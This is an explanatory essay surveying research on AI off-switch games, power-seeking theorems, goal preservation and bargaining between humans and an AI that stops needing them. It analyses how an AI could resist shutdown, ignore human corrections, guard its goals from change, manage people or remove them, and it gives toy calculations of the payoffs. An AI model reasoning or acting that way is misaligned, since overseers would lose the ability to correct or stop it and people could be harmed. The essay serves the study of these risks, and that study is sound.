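According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), Russell regards the off-switch result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", because if we can switch a machine off, we may be able to control it in other ways too. In Russell's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because there's a 60% chance that she'll approve, and when she does, the booking is worth 30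 on average.

Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, at 40.5 against 40. Her answer might not reflect what she wants, because Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. *Human Control* (2023) proves that this kind of AI will shut down when it should, but the proof relies on a similar assumption, that people never request a shutdown unnecessarily.

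Neth accepts that Rob seems right to ignore an unreliable answer if Rob started with reasonable beliefs about Alice. But the reason for making AI systems uncertain about human preferences was that nobody knows how to specify those preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. A system with strange starting beliefs could dismiss a sensible objection. Neth also argues that some agents wouldn't want to learn our preferences in the first place. For instance, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading.

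Programming errors cause a similar problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an AI with a 10% chance of having a sign error in the formula it uses to work out what people want. In half of those cases, the error makes it choose an action that leaves people 50 units worse off, whatever they tell it. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5 units, and people can gain at most 2, so they would be better off without the AI. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey. Forcing it to shut down on command does help, unless it can gain by avoiding the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something people can check more easily, such as one small verified part of the system.

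An AI can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine one that wants to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being stopped from drugging people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research group, makes the same point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

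Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that even an AI that is uncertain in the intended way would do better to learn what it should want by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer to them. This is less worrying if the AI has learned our values correctly, since we would lose control to something that wants what we want. It's much worse if the AI has an error like the one in Carey's example, because more observation might never correct the error.

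*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, shows that an AI may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human if it knows things that she doesn't. In the paper's example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion program is made for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running a program made for the old system is worth 3 on that system and −1 on the new one. Running a program made for the new system is worth 5 on that system and −5 on the old one. If the AI always asks first, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, which gives an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the AI runs the old system's program without asking and asks only about the new system's program,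 the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

An AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. If the AI could tell her everything it knew, she could safely make every decision herself, but a very capable AI might know far more than it could explain. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, so designers can't assume that better-informed people will have more control.

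*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty with other changes to how an AI ranks outcomes, such as leaving some pairs of options unranked. But all these versions of the game assume the AI is trying to help. If an agent's final goal doesn't include satisfying our preferences, uncertainty about them gives it no comparable reason to accept shutdown.

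### How easily an AI could manage people

An AI might also be able to control people, meaning get them to do what it wants or at least leave it alone. The AI's control over people can vary independently of people's control over the AI. For example, a chatbot might have great influence over its users while its developers could still switch it off at any time.

If an AI can manage people with little effort, it has less reason to remove them for its own safety. People who will never interfere are no threat, and they may still be useful. In that case, people would survive but would have lost control of the AI.

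Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a possible world in which even advanced AI can't manipulate people much more than other people already can. Better advertisements, for example, soon meet better resistance. In such a world, people would keep more control over AI, but a hostile system would also have more reason to fear them. Grace also points out that incentives usually keep even particularly evil people from doing anything too objectionable, though she thinks incentives probably do this for a narrower range of values in more capable agents.

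An AI's motive to remove people for its own safety might therefore be strongest at some middling level of capability. A weak system can't remove people, a stronger one might be able to while they could still shut it down, and a very strong one might have little to fear from them. This is an inference from the arguments above. Grace, Soares and Russell don't claim it, though Christiano comes close when he remarks that a weak AI might kill people in order to win.

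To make this more precise, let *T* be what a system expects to lose if it leaves people free to interfere, *M* the cost of managing them, and *K* the cost of removing them, including the loss of their help. If it didn't remove them, it would choose the cheaper of the other two options. Its gain from removing them is therefore

$$G = \min(T, M) - K$$

| | *T* | *M* | *K* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
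| Weak system | 50 | 80 | 200 | −150 |
| Middling system | 40 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Strong system | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

These numbers are invented, and the result for the strong system depends on how quickly each quantity falls as capability rises. If *K* fell to 0.1 instead of 2, the strong system would gain 0.4 from removing people. That is much less than the middling system gains, but a completely indifferent system would still remove people to get it. A system that valued human survival for its own sake at more than 0.4 would leave them alive. The calculation also leaves out the resources that people use, which could give the system a separate reason to remove them.

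If Soares is right about rivals, *T* might not fall much as capability rises, because a stronger AI would still be threatened by a rival as strong as itself. But the AI can't gain more than *M* from removing people, however large *T* is. If it can easily keep them from building a rival, it has only a small safety motive for killing them. If managing people stays hard, as it would in the world Grace describes, there may be no peak.

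## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

The arguments about resources and human control both rely on the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to gain power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for ideal agents in simple model worlds. It inspired several further theorems, and philosophers have since argued about how much we can learn about real AI systems from any of these results.

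### How the model defines power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that may change the state. A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means a more patient agent. An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

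They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most that an agent in state *s* can earn if its reward function is *R*. The power of the state is then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't do anything about it. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

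Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can move straight to any of *k* states and stay there will choose the one with the highest reward, which is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. Its power is 3/4 with three states and about 0.99 with a hundred.

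### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Now suppose the agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or go to one of *k* other states where it can remain as long as it likes. All of them are one step away. If the rewards for all *k* + 1 states come from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability

$$P(\text{shutdown is best}) = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

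This is 1 in 4 when *k* is 3, and 1 in 101 when *k* is 100.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count all the ways of reassigning its numbers to different states, so they don't need to assume that rewards are random. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 to the shutdown state and three others. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, which is again 1 in 4. When they say that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean most of these reassignments.

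Their general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the options after turning right include a copy of all the options after turning left, plus some more. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better. Each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so those favouring left can't be in the majority. This guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, although far more can favour right, as in the example with 100 states.

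An agent's patience affects its choice when some states are further away than others. Suppose shutdown is one step away and gives a reward of 0.1 per step from then on, while another state is five steps away and gives 1 per step, with no reward on the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, shutdown is worth 0.1 and the distant state about 0.06. With γ at 0.9, shutdown is worth 0.9 and the distant state about 5.9. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which ignore how long it takes to reach a state. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

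The same theorem implies that a robot free to roam a room will tend not to stay permanently in any particular spot. Shutdown differs from the other states only in that the agent can't leave it, so an agent whose goal is to end up elsewhere must never enter it, even if it has no fear of death.

An optimal agent also does not always take the route that gives it more power. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three possible final states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, those in which the state that only it reaches has the highest reward. For the rest, the second route reaches the best state sooner.

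### How capability enters

A more capable agent can reach more states. If a weak agent can reach only three states besides shutdown and a stronger one can reach 100, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown falls from 25% to about 1%, even though the range of possible goals hasn't changed.

An appendix to the paper shows a similar effect on power. An agent starts at a fork, with two final states beyond the left branch and three beyond the right. Reaching two of the three on the right takes one exact action out of an astronomically large number, so an agent is very unlikely to find them by chance. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random earns 0.5 on average. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states, it earns 0.75, and once it knows how to reach all five, about 0.83. The left branch gives the agent more power while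 it knows only the three easy states, since two of them are on the left, but the right branch gives it more once it knows all five.

The original theorems covered only optimal agents, but real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended them to a much wider class, retargetable decision procedures. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can switch it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to outcome A has *n* rearrangements that lead to outcome B, and no two of these rearrangements coincide, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes, two make death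 best and four make one of the fruits best.

The theorem also applies to procedures that few people would call ambitious, such as one that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. That procedure "tends to seek power" because more outcomes involve staying alive than dying. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are usually more retargetable, though they call this general claim speculation. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't learn to leave the first room, whatever items the designers reward, because it never finds out what lies beyond. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys are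 worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword if swords are worth more. Go-Explore, published in 2021, can probably find its way around the whole level. Capability is therefore a precondition for the effect, since a system can't choose a powerful position it doesn't know how to reach.

### From most possible goals to trained systems

We can use a count of goals to predict how often systems will avoid shutdown only if the systems' goals are roughly as varied as the reward functions in the count. Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some reassignments of rewards are more likely than others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

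In the second paper, Turner and Tadepalli also note that a trained system might not pursue its reward. Training uses reward to adjust a neural network, which changes how it behaves in new situations but doesn't guarantee that it will try to get more reward. Counting reward functions might therefore not be the same as counting the goals that systems end up with. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They also list cases in which the results don't apply or aren't worrying, including AI aligned with human interests. A robot that makes maps, for example, should keep itself from being deactivated.

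The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) develops the first of these problems much further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He calls the reassigned goals "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would lead him to rob her, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, three-quarters of the reassignments favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

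This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it's less persuasive as a reason to expect safe systems. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data would still reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But a system could reach that moral conclusion without caring about morality. Whether training makes it care is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorems or the example of the old lady.

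Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last, because the theorems seem to allow an easy fix. The fix is to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, there are 100 lasting states outside it, and rewards are drawn the same way for all of them, then the best state is in Dreamland about 91% of the time, so most agents will go there. If we accept this conclusion, we can solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, then their number doesn't matter, and we can't infer much from there being only one shutdown state.

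A defender of the theorems could reply that most of the goals we worry about concern the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips makes none in Dreamland, so all of Dreamland is a single outcome to it, whereas staying active could lead to many different numbers of paperclips. This seems right to me for paperclips, but a defender who argues this way concedes Thorstad's main point, because the conclusion now depends on an assumption about what the agent wants.

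### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Even if most capable agents did avoid shutdown, they might not harm anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often treat as one. Goal realisation is the claim that things like power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

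Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money and power, few do so at great expense to others, and hardly any seek permanent control over humanity.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that Turner and colleagues argue for the wrong premise. Their theorems suggest that an agent set on disempowering humanity would resist shutdown, which helps explain why we couldn't easily stop it, but not why it would want to disempower humanity. Power in their sense is just being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

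Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives an example in which it doesn't. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer. People and an AI system could compete for control of the off switch, though the system could win that competition without disempowering everyone.

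### Agents with random desires

Other philosophers have asked what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

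In a one-off choice between two acts, Gallow finds that Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst than the value of an act with a certain outcome. The bias can be modest. In his illustration, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also doesn't clearly favour self-preservation or self-improvement. Sia may not know what she'll choose once she is cleverer, so improving herself could leave more to chance.

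Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The example with *k* + 1 states illustrates the second bias, because avoiding shutdown gives the agent *k* further options. But more choices needn't mean more resources or more power over people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could even remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

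Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, defends what he calls a grain of truth in the claim that agents seek power by default. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, almost every agent will prefer the larger one and accept at least a small risk to get it.

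Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can always predict which choice is more likely. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected result for two kinds of agent, with a good outcome worth 1 and a bad one worth 0.

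| | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. To predict which position an unknown agent would choose, we'd have to know which kind is more common.

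This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with that much power, so most agents would want it unless they already expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would badly set back their goals. Tarsney thinks the theory will predict much less about AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to gain more power is often very risky.

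### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Turner's model and Tarsney's both assume that the agent's goals stay fixed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, challenge the idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that once Omohundro's chess robot has switched to checkers, it no longer has the goal of playing chess, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals.

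One reply, quoted in the LessWrong post on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that AI systems may well judge the whole future by their present values. Humans are roughly like this, current AI systems seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Such an agent has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because it can foresee that the change will lead to a future it now thinks is worse. The timing problem is more convincing for an agent whose goals drift than for one deciding today whether to let programmers edit it tomorrow. In both cases, whether an agent protects its goals depends on what those goals are about, as well as on its intelligence.

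### What follows for the correlation with capability

The theorems support a positive correlation between capability and avoiding shutdown if training leaves an agent's goals largely to chance. To see how much depends on that condition, suppose that training makes shutdown the agent's preferred state with probability *q*, and that otherwise its rewards are random, as in the example with *k* + 1 states. The probability that it avoids shutdown is then

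$$P(\text{avoids shutdown}) = (1-q)\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Probability that training succeeds (*q*) | Weak agent (*k* = 3) | Strong agent (*k* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 0.75% | 0.99% |

In every row, the stronger agent is about a third more likely to avoid shutdown. But training matters far more than the number of options. If *q* rose from 90% to 99% as agents became more capable, the chance of avoiding shutdown would fall from 7.5% to about 1%, and the correlation between capability and avoiding shutdown would be negative. If training became less reliable as capability rose, the correlation would be stronger than the theorems alone suggest. We can't tell from the theorems which is more likely.

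More capable agents could also have to give up less to gain power. Gallow is sceptical of this, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so any claim that sacrifices shrink with intelligence assumes something about the agent's desires. That objection seems too strict, since an agent that can acquire a resource in an hour instead of a year usually gives up less of whatever else it wants. Together with Tarsney's result about near-absolute power, this suggests that the theory predicts most about systems capable enough to have a realistic chance of taking control, which are the ones people worry about most.

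The theorems don't imply that more capable systems have less benevolent final goals. An agent that valued human welfare for its own sake would also have reasons to stay active and keep its options open, so if a system avoided shutdown, we still wouldn't know whether it was benevolent.

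## What happens when AI no longer needs humans

An AI that wanted more resources and had reason to resist shutdown might still treat people well if it needed them, just as a factory owner who cares nothing for the workers still pays them. That dependence would give people leverage, since they could withhold something the AI wanted or make it lose something. This leverage might not last as AI systems became more capable.

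AI systems currently depend on people almost completely. A post by AI Impacts, a research group, points out that data centres run on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. The chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, where much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop running. To avoid this, it would first have to test whether it could do all the work itself, and people would probably notice if it started manufacturing semiconductors. A commenter replied that the post overstates the difficulties because it makes no real effort to think of ways around them. But even if the post is right, this dependence protects people only while it lasts.

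### Comparative advantage

Some economists think AI could still need people even after it becomes better than them at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases this hope on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each worker does what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Some work will be worth leaving to people as long as computing power is scarce and they don't use any of it to do their jobs.

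However, nobody would pay the human doctor more than $200 for that hour, and she might not be able to live on it. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while wages collapsed and most of the gains went to the owners of capital. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the principle's simplifying assumptions no longer hold when AI is strong enough.

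Smith accepts that comparative advantage guarantees nothing. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care, which people could use more profitably in other ways once they had motor vehicles. Smith thinks the equivalent resource for humans and AI is energy. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford food. He doubts this will happen, partly because chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy, and partly because most governments would step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres use. He also assumed that people would own the AI and receive its profits, so his optimism depends on human control as well as on comparative advantage.

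### Giving AI systems the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI systems to have goals that people don't share, which would bring the two sides into conflict. Salib and Goldstein describe the default situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and a war that both start is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and the opponent gets nothing. Attacking then gets a side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks.

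Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little. Economic rights would allow many small trades over a long period, and they argue that the gains from these would far exceed the gains from war. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace in the example above, peace is worth 5 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth only 4, so neither side has a reason to do it. But if the AI later stops needing anything that people sell, peace is again worth only 3 to it, less than the 4 it would get by attacking.

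*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) defends a similar proposal. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make paperclips. If it stole or used violence, people might imprison it or switch it off, and it would make no more paperclips. If the law let it own property, it could buy wire instead. A commenter replied that a bargain between unequal parties can amount to extortion. The commenter argued that as war became less risky for AI systems and people had less to offer, the terms would get worse for people, until they were offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett thinks that laws can give most unaligned agents reasons to cooperate, but his example is an AI that can't easily escape punishment.

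### Why bargaining could end in war

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some division of resources to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model from international relations to ask whether humans and AI would find such a division. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources in dispute. The AI and humanity can then each expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%, of the original resources by fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is therefore better for both.

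The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance, it will demand at least 64%. If people think its chance is only 40%, they expect 48% from fighting and will offer at most 52%, so no deal would satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI because AI capabilities are hard to measure, no such war has ever happened, and many people might assume that AI systems could only ever be obedient servants.

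Even if people and the AI agree about each side's odds of winning a war, people may not trust the AI to keep a deal once it is stronger. Suppose there are two equal pots of resources, one to divide now and one later. People have a 90% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10% chance later, and whoever wins today takes both pots, less the 20% that the war destroys. People can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 pots from attacking now. If they wait, they can get at most 1.28 pots, made up of all of the first and 0.28 of the second, because the AI could expect 0.72 of the second pot from fighting later. So they attack, even though the AI would promise them 1.5 pots for peace if it could bind itself to the promise. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and increasing trade so that both sides would lose more by fighting.

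Such a war might also be hard to limit. Human armies can spare each other's civilians and cities because each side has its own to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities. Goldstein applies this analysis only to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models explain little about far stronger systems, just as they explain little about people who step on anthills.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, is more optimistic about those far stronger systems. Thompson considers an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that gives no weight to their welfare. It may still prefer to tax people rather than take everything, because people who lose everything will produce less next year. Suppose it could either seize 100 units now and 10 in every later year, or collect 40 a year in tax. It would choose the tax if it valued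 next year's resources at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be that patient. But this assumes the AI needs people to produce what it wants. If it could get 50 a year by running people's mines itself, it would seize the mines however patient it was.

### A model of the end of dependence

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines what happens to people as AI stops depending on them. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other. Mohseni compares how people fare under a peaceful bargain with how they fared before AI, so people in the model can lose even without a war.

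People and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and their welfare is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. This is the baseline, *b*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive (*s* = 10), people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. In general, the share they need is *x_h* = 1/*s*.

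The AI gets the rest. Its capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help, from 0 (it can do nothing alone) to 1 (it doesn't need people at all). People help only if they get at least some minimum share, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. The AI's output is κ(1 − *x*) with their help and κθ(1 − *x*) without it. Its overall payoff is

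$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\,u_H(x)$$

where *G* is its output and α is the weight it gives to human welfare for its own sake. Mohseni calls α the AI's alignment, and it is also a measure of benevolence.

If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline welfare, which was 0.63 before AI existed. With δ at 0.5, they are left with about 0.32, the worst outcome they would have to accept in a bargain.

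### How long exchange can protect people

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0). With their help, it produces κ(1 − *x*). With all the resources and no help, it produces κθ. It therefore gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is more than *x_h*. Mohseni's first proposition is that a share good for both sides exists only if

$$\theta < 1 - x_h$$

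provided that the minimum share that sustains human labour is no larger than *x_h*. With *s* = 10, people need a tenth of the resources, so exchange can keep them above the baseline only while θ is below 0.9. If the AI could do 95% as well without people, it would gain at most 5% from their help, and it wouldn't pay them 10% for it. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but their work would be worth less to the AI than the resources they needed.

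This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. A highly capable AI that still relied on human electricians would have to pay them, while a less capable one with its own robots and chip factories might not. The argument that capability ends people's leverage therefore also depends on the assumption that more capable systems will be more independent, which Mohseni makes openly. That seems likely if AI can eventually do all human work and robots can run the supply chain, but he accepts that AI might always depend on people if new tasks for them keep appearing.

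Threats can also give people leverage. Suppose people could destroy 20 units of a fully independent AI's output. If κ is 100, that is a fifth of its output, and the AI would rather give people their tenth than lose a fifth. If κ is 1,000, the same damage is only a fiftieth of its output, less than people's share, so the threat is no longer enough. In both cases the AI would do better without people, so it has a reason to remove them if it would lose little by doing so.

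Mohseni's second proposition is that an AI with enough bargaining power can push people below the baseline while it still needs them. In the extreme case, it gives them only what keeps them working or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is better for them. If a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working and *s* is 10, their welfare is 1 − *e*^−0.5, or about 0.39. That is less than two-thirds of what they had before AI, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them. In one of Mohseni's illustrations, people need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle protect them until θ reached about 0.67. But the AI's bargaining power grows as θ rises, and they fall below the baseline when θ is only about 0.34.

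Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, though never above 1 − θ. Competition between people would lower it, because groups that can each supply what the AI needs would undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Control of a scarce input such as chips might therefore protect only the people who have it. In an example where 5% of people control what the AI depends on, they stay above the baseline without any benevolence from the AI until θ is about 0.92. The other 95% need an α of 0.81 to stay above it when θ is only 0.5. This gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, but the assumption seems realistic for people the AI could easily replace with one another.

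### How much benevolence an independent AI would need

Once θ reaches 1, an AI with no concern for people loses by leaving them anything, unless they can threaten it. Leaving them the share they need costs it κ*x_h* of output, to which it gives weight 1 − α. In return, it gets human welfare of *b*, to which it gives weight α. Rearranging this gives the lower bound in Mohseni's third proposition:

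$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b}$$

The bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the exact requirement is slightly higher, because the AI stops giving people resources once the next unit is worth more to it than to them.

The table shows both figures for *s* = 10. The last column shows how well off people would be if α stayed at 0.9 while capability rose, assuming the AI has all the bargaining power and that people would lose half their baseline welfare if bargaining failed.

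| Capability (κ) | Lower bound on α | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Human welfare if α is 0.9 (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.32 |

The AI in the last column gives the same weight to human welfare in every row, but that weight is no longer enough once each unit of resources achieves much more of its other goal. In the model, people therefore need more benevolence from more capable systems. This result doesn't show that such systems are less benevolent, because Mohseni chooses α rather than predicting it from capability. (He has a separate result about competition between AI variants, in which the less benevolent ones can spread.) If developers could raise α as fast as the requirement rose, people would stay above the baseline.

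The values of α only have meaning relative to the units of measurement. If we measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, a κ of 100 would become 10, and the lower bound on α would fall from 0.94 to 0.61, although the AI hadn't changed. An α of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that an AI is 94% benevolent, and we can't compare it with a score from a test of a real system. In any units, though, the lower bound approaches 1 as κ rises and *s* stays the same.

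### Growth could make people cheap to keep

AI might also make people's own resources more productive, so that they need a smaller share. The lower bound depends on κ*x_h*, which equals κ/*s*. If κ and *s* both start at 10 and grow equally fast, the bound stays at about 0.61 however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni concedes this, and says the claim about near-perfect alignment depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. This premise is that, as capability rises, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people at the baseline.

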